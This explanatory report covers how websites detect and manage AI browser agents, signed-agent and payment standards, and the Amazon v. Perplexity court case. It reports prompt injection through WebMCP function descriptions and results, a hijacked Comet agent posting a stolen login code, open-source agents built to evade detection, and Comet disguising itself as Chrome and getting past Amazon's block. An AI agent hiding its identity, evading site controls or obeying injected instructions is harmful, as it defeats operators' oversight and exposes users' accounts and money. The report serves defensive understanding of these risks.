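Between July and September 2026, the fraud-prevention company Arkose Labs classified 77.4% of AI agent sessions on its customers' sites as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions from known bots, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*. The remaining 22.6% of agent sessions weren't necessarily malicious. Arkose also identified 70.5% of registration sessions as attempts to create fake accounts, but Lagonsin doesn't say how many of those involved an AI agent. Most agents seem to be doing ordinary tasks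 on some of the same pages that attackers target.

### Declared names

The simplest way to recognise a bot is by its user agent, the line of text in which every browser sends its name and version. A cooperative bot puts its own name there. The site operator can then block requests that carry that name, or set rules for the bot in robots.txt, a public file that lists the parts of the site bots should avoid.

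Robots.txt and the name a bot sends to a website are useful only if the bot cooperates. A bot can ignore robots.txt, and most browser agents send the name of the ordinary browser they run in instead of their own. Arkose found no verified identity in 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate. Amazon has demanded that Perplexity's Comet identify itself, which led to a legal dispute.

Automated visitors can also give a false name. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on an online marketplace in October 2026. In one week, the site received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error, because the traffic came from a credential-stuffing operation rather than the agent. The false traffic was about one and a half times as large as all the genuine agent traffic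 that the security company Cequence counted across five industries that week.

A site that admitted visitors by name would have let this attack in, and blocking that name would also have turned away the real agent's users. Signed requests address this problem for agents whose developers adopt them, because they let a site verify who runs a visitor.

### Network addresses

Each request also comes from an IP address, which often shows whether the visitor is on a home connection or in a data centre. Few people browse from data centres, so site operators are more suspicious of those addresses. A site may therefore block an agent's remote browser but admit the same company's browser extension on the user's laptop.

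Websites also consider how many requests come from one IP address. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on live websites and met more bot checks as they sent more requests from one address. But a busy address doesn't always mean a bot, since everyone in an office may share one.

### Browser traits

A script on a page can read dozens of details about the visitor's browser and computer, such as the screen size, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores. Many visitors share any one of these details, but the combination can be rare enough to work as a fingerprint.

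*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested how well such fingerprints identify browser agents. Agents in remote browsers were fairly distinctive. Manus, for example, always reported 4 GB of memory and six processor cores. Agents on a user's own computer mostly showed that computer's traits. Atlas, Claude in Chrome and Browser Use all produced the same fingerprint on the researchers' Mac. A site that blocked that fingerprint could also block people using a similar Mac without an agent.

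Operators can learn more by comparing many sessions. Pogorelec describes a telecom company that noticed a new stream of traffic in September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent. Over three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. Each visitor looked like an ordinary desktop browser.

A browser update revealed that this traffic was automated, but only when many sessions were viewed together. The company's customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, while this traffic went from almost none to about 98% on it in 48 hours, probably because one operator had updated a whole fleet of remote browsers.

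### Typing, scrolling and pointer movement

Websites can tell agents from people by their behaviour, even when their browsers look identical. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website with pages for three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying to a forum discussion. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each: ChatGPT Atlas, ChatGPT's cloud-based agent, Claude in Chrome, Comet, Manus, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. They also recorded 546 runs by 56 students. Scripts on the pages logged each visitor's browser traits, keystrokes, scrolling and pointer movements.

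The students typed slowly and unevenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT's cloud agent pasted whole passages instead. Claude normally filled in fields without keystrokes. Browser Use, Manus and Skyvern typed, but averaged less than a hundredth of a second between keys.

The agents scrolled in jumps. Their pointers appeared directly at each place they clicked, whereas a student's pointer left a continuous trail.

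Pointer jumps may not occur in every product or version. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded pointer movements of more than 150 pixels in one test with Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. It also found large differences between agents. Only Browser Use and the agent framework AutoGen clicked a button that was hidden unless the pointer was over a panel.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria then trained a classifier, also called FP-Agent, to label each run as one of the seven agents or a person. They measured its accuracy with the F<sub>1</sub> score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R). For a given label, precision is the share of runs assigned that label that truly belong to it, and recall is the share of runs truly belonging to it that the classifier labels correctly.

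F<sub>1</sub> = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The researchers first tested FP-Agent on new runs of the tasks used to train it. They then trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third.

| Signals | Familiar tasks | New task: forum | New task: shopping | New task: flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser traits | 0.82 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
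| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Using behaviour alone, the classifier was almost perfectly accurate on familiar tasks but much less accurate on new ones. A flight form requires different actions from a forum, so the classifier had partly learned how each agent handles particular pages. Adding browser traits restored most of the accuracy. Some of this gain may have come from the classifier recognising the agents' computers. The agents used the same few machines in training and testing, whereas on the public web each user's computer is different.

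FP-Agent also assigned each visitor one of eight fixed labels. None of them covers a new agent, although a new agent might still look unlike a person. Accuracy levelled off after about one minute of observation with both kinds of signal and three minutes with behaviour alone. That may be soon enough to check a purchase, but an attempt to sign in with a stolen password can be over in seconds.

The FP-Agent paper compares its detector with the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites. Cloudflare's controls blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself to Cloudflare. The other six agents completed their tasks. The comparison favours FP-Agent because it was trained on these seven agents, and it doesn't show how well Cloudflare's paid products would perform.

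### How long these signals last

Agents are detectable mostly because of their harnesses. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) studied agents that control the browser through Playwright, a widely used automation tool. The detectable signal came from how such software produces clicks and other events, not from the model's cycle of reasoning and acting. Only one type of classifier detected every agent, and it relied on coincidental clues such as missing scroll events.

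An update to the harness could remove a detection signal even if the model stays the same. Two agents with different models may look alike to a website if they share the same automation software.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria concluded that the agents they tested don't actively evade detection by default, but expect future agents to behave more like people. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found features meant to avoid detection in every open-source agent it examined. A detector that works today will need regular retraining, and a website operator can't assume that a visitor who passes it is human.

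### CAPTCHAs

A website operator who suspects a visitor is a bot often shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), and every agent did much worse, including the best one, which used OpenAI's o3.

The gap has since narrowed for some puzzles. *HLL* (2026) tested newer models on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA. Several models copied text from an image perfectly or nearly perfectly, but models had more trouble clicking icons in a set order and putting shuffled tiles back in place. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, but it still made mistakes on some kinds of CAPTCHA.

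Models have improved since then, so passing a CAPTCHA is now weak evidence that a visitor is human. An agent could also ask its user to solve the puzzle and then carry on. Websites can make the puzzles harder, but then more people will fail them.

### Rate limits, extra login checks and blocks

A rate limit caps how many requests or sign-in attempts a visitor can make in a given time. It works well against attacks that depend on volume and hardly affects an agent acting for one customer. But if the website counts requests by network address, the limit may block a remote browser service that runs many customers' agents from the same few addresses.

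An extra login check, such as a code sent to the account holder's phone, can stop someone who has only a stolen password, but it doesn't keep out agents. The personal agent at the telecom company signed in and completed the multi-factor checks, then reviewed bills and put new devices in shopping baskets. The customers had presumably approved the sign-ins.

A code sent to an inbox that the agent can open, as in Brave's demonstration, gives little assurance that the account holder approved anything. Approval on a separate device gives more assurance.

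A website's bluntest response to an automated visitor is to block it. Blocking takes few resources and doesn't require the site to judge what the visitor wants, but it also turns away agents acting for customers.

### What blocking costs legitimate agents

Blocks affect both users and researchers, as the blocked runs in ClawBench showed. In October 2026, Pham-Dinh and colleagues measured blocking across the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web. They ran all the tasks twice and recorded every case in which the agent's final answer reported a CAPTCHA, a refusal or another bot check. They didn't solve CAPTCHAs or try to get past the checks.

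The researchers removed a site from their main evaluation if at least half of the runs on it ended this way. This removed nine sites and, with them, 20 of the 300 tasks. The sites included the retailer Target, the pharmacy chain CVS and Google Shopping, where people might well want an agent's help. CAPTCHAs at login or sign-up didn't count, since a task might not require an account.

Google Shopping stopped all eight runs, but Drugs.com was inconsistent and stopped 9 of 16. On the remaining sites, only 5 of 560 runs ended at a bot check, all on one apartment-rental site.

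Removing the 20 tasks hardly changed the score of the one agent that Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran on both sets. It completed 25.7% of the full set and 26.1% of the reduced one. The effect would be larger for a stronger agent, which would complete more of the 20 tasks if it weren't blocked. An agent that completed 80% of the other 280 tasks would score 74.7% on the full set if all nine sites blocked it every time.

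One blocked site can affect the overall score more when a test covers fewer websites. WebVoyager has 43 tasks on Cambridge Dictionary, and 93% of runs on those tasks ended at a Cloudflare check. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed them, along with 64 other tasks that were impossible or out of date, the same agent's score rose from 60.3% to 69.2%. The blocked site accounts for only part of that increase.

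The excluded sites also depend on where the agent runs. Different sites might block it on another research group's network, so two groups can get different scores for the same agent. The removal rule avoids one bias, because it depends on whether a site blocked the agent and not on whether the agent solved the task. But a score on the reduced set only measures how well an agent works on sites that let it in. A user who wants to know whether it can fill a basket at Target needs a score that includes the blocked sites.

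### When a customer and a fraudster use the same agent

A customer might ask an agent to sign in to a phone company's website and order a new handset. A fraudster with the customer's stolen password might ask the same agent to do the same. The two sessions may have the same browser traits, typing and pointer movements. The company can detect that both visitors are agents, but it needs to know which one is acting for the account holder.

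Legitimate agents can look more suspicious than attackers. The agent Instinct uses techniques that Arkose associates with fraud, and 96.8% of its sessions appeared to be medium or high risk, but Arkose didn't link any of those sessions to an attack. It also found no attacks by Meta's personal agent, Muse, which appears to websites as a Chrome browser.

Conventional detection can also miss malicious bots. At one consumer brand, Cequence's system blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic had bot scores too low to trigger conventional detection.

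Both companies recommend judging visitors by what they do. Even a perfect agent detector wouldn't reveal who sent the agent, but a visitor that only opens the sign-in page and fails every time is probably an attacker, whatever name it gives. The telecom company took this approach with its new visitors. It classified more than 270,000 of their transactions as automated but not malicious and let the traffic continue under monitoring. Arkose and Cequence sell this kind of analysis, so they have an interest in recommending it, but FP-Agent's results also support it.

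Cequence also advises operators to reserve extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. In its sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products, so most visits would not trigger these checks. Publishers may still object to agents that only read pages, because those visits can cost them advertising income.

In the handset example, the phone company could ask the customer to approve the order on a device already linked to the account. This would block the fraudster's order and interrupt the customer only once. It would also help if a web page had hijacked the customer's own agent, provided the customer read the details before approving. A bank can justify asking for approval more often than a shop can, because a fraudulent transfer is usually worse than a small fraudulent purchase.

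### People mistaken for bots

Even an accurate detector can misjudge many people when agents are a small share of visitors. Let b be the share of visitors that are agents, s the share of agents that the detector flags, and f the share of people it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged visitor really is an agent is:

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Suppose agents make up 1% of a million visits, and the detector flags 99% of agent visits but also 1% of human visits. It flags 9,900 of each, so a site that blocks every flagged visit blocks as many human visits as agent visits.

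A CAPTCHA is gentler, but about 660 of those 9,900 people would still fail it at the 93.3% success rate that people achieved in Open CaptchaWorld. Real sites may use easier puzzles or allow more attempts, though each attempt takes time.

A detector trained on FP-Agent's data would probably mistake some groups of people for agents more often than others. The paper's data on human behavior came from 56 undergraduates at one university. Someone who browses with a keyboard because they can't use a mouse leaves no pointer trail, and someone who uses a password manager may fill in a form without typing. The detector could mistake either of them for an agent.

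## How agents can identify themselves and use sanctioned routes

Pointer movements and network addresses are inconclusive evidence that a visitor is an agent, and websites that rely on them sometimes mistake people for agents. The company that runs an agent, its operator, could instead declare the agent and let the site check the claim. Sites can also build routes for agents, such as a checkout that accepts their payments or a function that lets them search for flights without using a calendar.

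### Why robots.txt and names fall short

Websites used robots.txt files to manage crawlers, which visit many pages on a company's behalf. AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt rules also apply to an agent that opens a page because a user asked it to. OpenAI and Google describe their positions in their own documentation, and TollBit (2026) quotes Google's. Search Engine Journal reports the positions of Perplexity and Anthropic.

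| Company | Visitor | Position on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply" |
| Google | Google-Agent | Generally ignores the rules |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores the rules |
| Anthropic | All three of its bots | Respects the rules |

OpenAI's reason is that a user starts each visit. Google likewise separates its common crawlers, which always respect robots.txt on automatic crawls, from tools that fetch a page at a user's request. An ordinary browser doesn't consult robots.txt either when someone types in an address. But an agent can open dozens of pages to answer one question, so its visits can burden a site much as a crawler's do. OpenAI's documentation used to apply robots.txt to ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

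Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT-User opened forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files. Robots.txt is also too crude for agents that take actions on a site. For example, a shop can't use it to let an agent fill a basket but require the customer's approval before payment.

A bot's declared name is easy to fake, and relying on it also causes problems for honest agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. The agent may need to send Chromium's name for pages to display properly, but then it has no clear way to tell the site that it is an agent. Published lists of network addresses help identify agents, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers and reassign them over time.

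### Web Bot Auth step by step

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that replaces the declared name with a cryptographic signature. It uses a pair of keys. The operator signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Suppose an agent in a remote browser visits a shop:

1. The operator publishes its public key at an address on its own domain.
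2. Before the browser sends a request, the operator's software signs parts of it with the private key. These include the shop's domain and the times at which the signature was created and expires.
3. The browser sends the request with three extra headers. One contains the signature, one lists what the signature covers, and one gives the address of the public key.
4. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and stores a copy for later requests.
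5. It checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the shop can allow, limit or block the visitor according to the address that published the key.

The operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the shop identifies the operator by its address, not its key. A check can fail because the signature is wrong or because the shop couldn't fetch the key. Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish these cases, since an outage at the operator's end isn't evidence of an attack.

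The protection depends on how much of the request the operator signs. The draft standard requires the operator to sign only the site's domain or the full web address. If the signature covers only the domain, anyone who intercepts the request can reuse the signature on that site, for any page and with any contents, until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about one minute because it doesn't check whether someone has used a signature before.

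A signature also does not cover the body of a request unless the operator chooses to include it. When an agent submits a form with a new delivery address, the address is normally in the body, so a valid signature on that request may not verify the address the shop received.

If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its list. Sites that stored a copy of the list may accept the stolen key until they next refresh their copy.

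### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a particular address signed the request. It identifies the operator only if the site already knows who controls that address. If a site knows that Google controls agent.bot.goog, a signature tied to that address is good evidence that the visitor is Google's. If the address is unfamiliar, the site can only recognise the same visitor next time, and a dishonest operator can switch to a new address.

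The signature doesn't show that the user agreed to the action. It also doesn't show that the agent is still working for the user, because the operator's software signs a hijacked agent's requests in the same way. If Comet had signed its requests in Brave's demonstration, the request that posted the stolen login code to Reddit would also have had a valid signature.

Meunier and Major give the example of Alice's agent, which uses another company's remote browser. If both the agent and the browser sign a request, the site can tell that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act. Their draft leaves such delegation to future standards.

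A missing signature proves even less. Most requests have none, including those from people.

Even when a site recognises the operator, thousands of users may share the same agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats this as the central problem with remotely hosted agents. A site that blocks the agent to stop one abusive user also blocks everyone else who uses it. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare now offers its customers a "Hashed User ID" that lets them act against one account on a shared agent. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition to develop standards for showing whom an agent works for, but hasn't named the members.

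### Adoption in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is in use but isn't a finished standard. Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025. On 1 September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the specification as a draft. The group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*.

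Several large companies already sign some of their traffic. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Amazon signs those from AgentCore, its service for running other developers' agents. In May 2026, Google added instructions for checking its signatures, but it calls the system experimental, signs only some requests, and advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta's personal agent, Muse, began signing requests around 12 October without any announcement, and that few of its requests were signed by the end of that month.

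Most agent traffic therefore remains unsigned. Arkose's figures on unverified agents predate Meta's small test of signing with Muse, but the test is unlikely to have changed them much. For now, a site that admitted only signed agents would turn away most of the agents its customers use.

### Paying through an agent

Payment companies need more than the operator's identity, because someone has to bear the loss if a customer disputes an order. Three protocols published in autumn 2025 deal with different parts of a purchase.

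Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop recognise an approved shopping agent and tell whether it is there to browse or to pay. Both this protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on the same signatures as Web Bot Auth.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, covers checkout. An assistant such as ChatGPT sends the order to the shop, which returns the price and delivery options. After the user approves, the assistant sends a payment token that works only at that shop and only up to a maximum amount. The shop remains the seller, and the assistant doesn't have to type a card number into a web page.

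Google's Agent Payments Protocol focuses on recording what the user authorised. In the version Google published in September 2025, the user cryptographically signs records called mandates. For a return flight from Seattle to Anchorage, a user who is present for the purchase sees the final basket and signs a mandate for those exact flights and their price. A user who wants the agent to buy later, when a cheap fare appears, signs a mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as the dates and a limit of $400. The seller and the payment company can compare the order with the mandate, which either side can use as evidence in a dispute.

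For payments, a signed mandate could supply what the service in Hossen's tests lacked, a secure way to learn what the user had authorised.

A mandate only protects against purchases that break its conditions, though. With a $400 limit, a hijacked or easily swayed agent could still buy a $390 flight with two stops when a direct one cost $250. A user who signs a basket without reading it also gets little protection from an unwanted extra.

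*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends a similar check for actions other than payments. The user's permission would state what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when the permission ends. For each important request, the service would verify the operator's signature, compare the action with the permission, and apply its own limits, such as capping spending or asking the user again. It would then send the user a receipt. The service's own limits matter most when an agent has no signature or is under an attacker's control, because they don't depend on the agent being trustworthy.

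Agents still seem to make little use of these routes. Loosemore wrote in August 2026 that agents were beginning to make payments on their own, but only "at the margins".

Some sites would also like to charge agents for reading. Cloudflare began testing payments from crawlers in July 2025. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that the company announced wallets for AI agents in August 2026 and extended paid access beyond crawlers. Payments would give publishers some income from visits without advertising. Wallets would also give agents money to spend, which makes a spending limit more important.

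### One function call instead of a dozen clicks

An agent with permission to buy a flight still has to find one, and date pickers are among the controls that agents handle badly. Suppose it is December and the user wants to fly to Anchorage on 11 June and return on 14 June. After filling in the airports, the agent might open the calendar, click forward six times to reach June, choose the departure date, open the return calendar, choose the return date, confirm and press "Search". Any of these 12 clicks could miss its target or land after the page has changed.

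A typed action replaces them with one function call:

`search_flights(from="SEA", to="ANC", depart="2027-06-11", return="2027-06-14")`

A typed function specifies what kind of value each input must be, such as an airport code or a date. The site can reject an impossible date immediately, and it returns a list of flights with labelled prices and times instead of a page the agent has to interpret.

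*Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) argues that websites should offer their most useful operations as typed actions, which are functions that agents can call. Many sites already have programming interfaces for outside developers, but these often cover only part of a task. A travel site's interface might provide fares, for example, while seat selection and refunds work only on its web pages, in the user's signed-in session. A typed action can call the programming interface where one exists and otherwise run a tested script that clicks through the page.

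Typed actions also let the agent write a short program, which helps when a task has many similar steps. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants hotels in Anchorage ranked by their total distance from several museums. The agent can run a loop that calls a directions function for each hotel-museum pair, then adds up the distances for each hotel. An ordinary browser agent given the same request never calculated those totals.

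Jiang, Xi and colleagues built functions for more than ten websites and used them to complete over 100 tasks without a failure. They wrote the functions for their own prototype, so the result shows that the approach can work but not how well it would work across the web. Someone also has to repair a function's script whenever the page it runs on changes, though one developer can fix it for every agent.

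WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that would let a page tell the browser which functions it offers, with a description and a list of inputs for each. An agent in that browser could then call those functions instead of looking for buttons.

### Measured gains from simpler changes

A site can help agents without offering functions for them to call. In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) built two versions of an online shop with the same products, prices and checkout. The second version labelled its controls more clearly and provided product data in a machine-readable form. Each of three models attempted five tasks ten times on each version, for 300 runs in total.

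| Model | Ordinary shop | Agent-ready shop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 88% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 64% | 94% |
| All runs | 49.3% | 89.3% |

The percentages count only runs that met every main requirement. If partly successful runs count too, the improvement shrinks to 13 points, from 78% to 91.3%, because much of the gain came from runs that had been nearly right. Agents also needed fewer steps, 6.49 on average instead of 9.31.

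The gains were also uneven, with better labels helping agents find information more than they helped them reason. Success at extracting product details rose from 23.3% to 100%, but the improvements on the two tasks about meeting several constraints and finding a shop policy were small enough to be due to chance.

The second shop also had some extra content, such as clearer descriptions of what each product was for, so labels and data formats may not explain the whole difference. Newer models would probably do better on the ordinary shop, which would leave less room for improvement. The experiment didn't test WebMCP, so it didn't measure how much function calls would add.

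### Functions can carry injections too

In June 2026, Chrome warned in its WebMCP guidance that attackers can manipulate agents through the tools they are built to trust (Montti, 2026, *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*).

The risk arises because the model reads a function's description before the call and its result afterwards, and both are text from a website. A malicious site could put instructions for the model in the description. An honest shop could also accidentally pass on an attacker's instructions in a review if its function returns customer reviews. A function might also do something other than what its name suggests. For example, one named `check_price` could place an order, and the model can't tell this from the name.

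Typed actions make some defences easier. Before a payment, the browser can read the amount and recipient from the function's inputs and show them to the user, which is harder when it sees only a click at a screen position. But the site labels those inputs, so this helps most when the site is honest and the attacker is a third party. On a malicious site, the agent still needs limits that the site can't influence, such as a mandate checked by the payment company.

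### Who decides which agents may act

Site operators have good reasons to want agents identified. More than half of the traffic to sites on Cloudflare's network is now automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). When an agent makes a disputed purchase or someone uses an agent to misuse a password, the site often bears the loss without knowing who was responsible.

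Identification can also help agents. Slides on reCAPTCHA (Google's bot-detection service) presented to the IETF group describe agents as "guilty by association", because security systems treat all automation as a sign of abuse. A legitimate agent can avoid this by proving where it comes from.

The objection to signed identities is that a few companies could end up deciding which agents may use the web. Any developer can publish a key and sign requests with Web Bot Auth without anyone's approval. But a signature is useful only if sites accept it, and many sites leave that decision to Cloudflare. To become a "signed agent" with Cloudflare, an agent must sign its requests and comply with the company's policy. Agent Community, a group critical of this arrangement, calls the programme "centralized and curated" and says that applicants must also reach a minimum volume of traffic. Such a threshold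 would favour established companies over new developers with few users. Browserbase, which works with Cloudflare, compares a signed identity to a passport that is only as useful as the number of partners that accept it.

Cloudflare has a commercial interest in both websites and agents, because it sells protection to the former and hosts the latter. Its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) states that "no single gatekeeper should control participation" and proposes a test for any new system, which is that anyone should still be able to build their own device or browser and get access to the web.

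The same post argues that signatures suit large platforms but not individual users, who shouldn't have to identify themselves to read a page. Cloudflare favours anonymous tokens for individuals. A trusted issuer checks something about a visitor, for instance that it solved a challenge, and gives it a token. A site can verify the token without learning who the visitor is or linking the visit to earlier ones. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it would develop such a system, called Private Access Control Tokens, with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify.

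Anonymous tokens protect privacy, but access still depends on getting one from an issuer the site trusts. Cloudflare concedes that a system built to prove one thing could later be used to require another, such as a device from an approved manufacturer, which would shut out people with older or unusual devices. The list of partners also gives critics some grounds for concern, since it includes the makers of the main browsers and a large shopping platform.

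Sites can reduce the power of gatekeepers by asking for identification only when they need it. A shop can protect a product page from overload by limiting how fast any visitor loads it, whether or not the visitor signs its requests. For an expensive order, the account holder's approval matters more than the agent's brand, and a small developer's agent can obtain that approval as easily as Google's can. A signature is most useful between these two cases, such as when a site wants to give a well-behaved agent a higher limit or report a fault to its operator.

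Signing also lets a site reliably recognise an agent and block it, so developers who expect a block have a reason to leave their agents unsigned and let them pass as ordinary browsers. Amazon's lawsuit over Comet concerns this practice.

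## What contracts and courts say about agents in user accounts

If an Amazon customer lets an agent shop through their account but Amazon forbids it, whose permission counts? The customer places and pays for the orders, but the account consists of records on Amazon's computers, and customers accept Amazon's conditions when they use the account.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in a US court over the Comet browser. An appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026. It found that customers access Amazon's computers when they use Comet and that Perplexity probably doesn't, so it didn't have to decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission.

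### The law before browser agents

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1984 to combat hacking. It is chiefly a criminal law, but companies can also sue under it. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, listed what a company in Amazon's position has to prove:

- The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
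- It had no authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
- It obtained information by doing so.
- The information came from a "protected computer", which now includes almost any computer connected to the internet.
- The resulting losses came to at least $5,000 within a year.

Three earlier cases shaped the argument over the first two points.

Power Ventures, the defendant in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, it sent messages through Facebook to its users' friends, with the users' consent, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held Power liable for what it did after that warning. The users' consent did not override Facebook's refusal, which made this the best precedent for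 Amazon.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for his job. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to access the database, even though his reason was forbidden. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* recounts the court's warning that if every breach of a website's terms were a crime, the law would cover a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

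In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the data company hiQ copied information from public LinkedIn profiles. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case after *Van Buren*. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit again upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, reasoning that the public parts of a website have no limits on access. This reasoning was less useful to Perplexity, because Comet's agent works inside password-protected accounts.

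### How the dispute began

Perplexity and Amazon had clashed before Comet existed. In 2024, Perplexity offered a feature called Buy with Pro, which placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) wrote that this broke the terms of Amazon Prime and could make returns difficult for customers. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store unless the companies reached a deal.

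Comet works differently because its agent uses the customer's own account. According to Kaba, Amazon noticed in August 2025 that Comet was presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the agent, but within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the block. The companies disagree about part of this account, namely whether Perplexity knowingly changed the name that the agent sends to websites.

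That name was central to the dispute. Amazon's Conditions of Use include "Agent Terms", which require agents to identify themselves. If Comet's agent complied, Amazon could recognise and block it with a simple rule.

Kaba's letter, dated 31 October 2025, gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply. Amazon sued on 4 November under the CFAA and California's equivalent law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It called Perplexity an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025).

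Amazon said that hidden agents put customers' data at risk, and Kaba cited press reports of Brave's work on prompt injection in Comet. He also argued that the agent might miss the best price or delivery option. For example, it didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way to the customer. According to Mondaq, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

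Li and colleagues' tests of shopping agents partly support both companies, because the agents sometimes chose badly on their own but did much worse when a shop promoted certain products.

### The injunction of March 2026

A full trial can take years, so Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep Comet's agent out while the case continued. To get one, a company has to show that it will probably win, that it faces harm that money can't easily repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour the order.

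Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction in a short order on 9 March 2026, after indicating at a hearing that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". As in *Power Ventures*, the website's refusal outweighed the user's permission. She also accepted that Amazon had lost more than $5,000, largely because its employees had spent many hours developing tools to detect and block Comet.

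The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's password-protected accounts and from creating accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. Perplexity wanted Amazon to post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong. Chesney refused because she had too little information to estimate those losses, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

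The ban never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week, Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold until it decided the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### Why the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. Smith's opinion, written for a panel of three judges, turned on how information travels when someone uses Comet to shop:

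1. Comet, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The agent takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers choose the next step and send instructions back to the user's computer.
4. Comet carries out the instructions there, and any new request to Amazon comes from the user's computer.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Smith took the clearest account of this arrangement from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

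The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. Smith concluded that the agent can't break this law, because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Van Buren* treats access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database. By that definition, the user entered Amazon's computers with the agent's help, and Perplexity did not, because it only received screenshots and sent back instructions.

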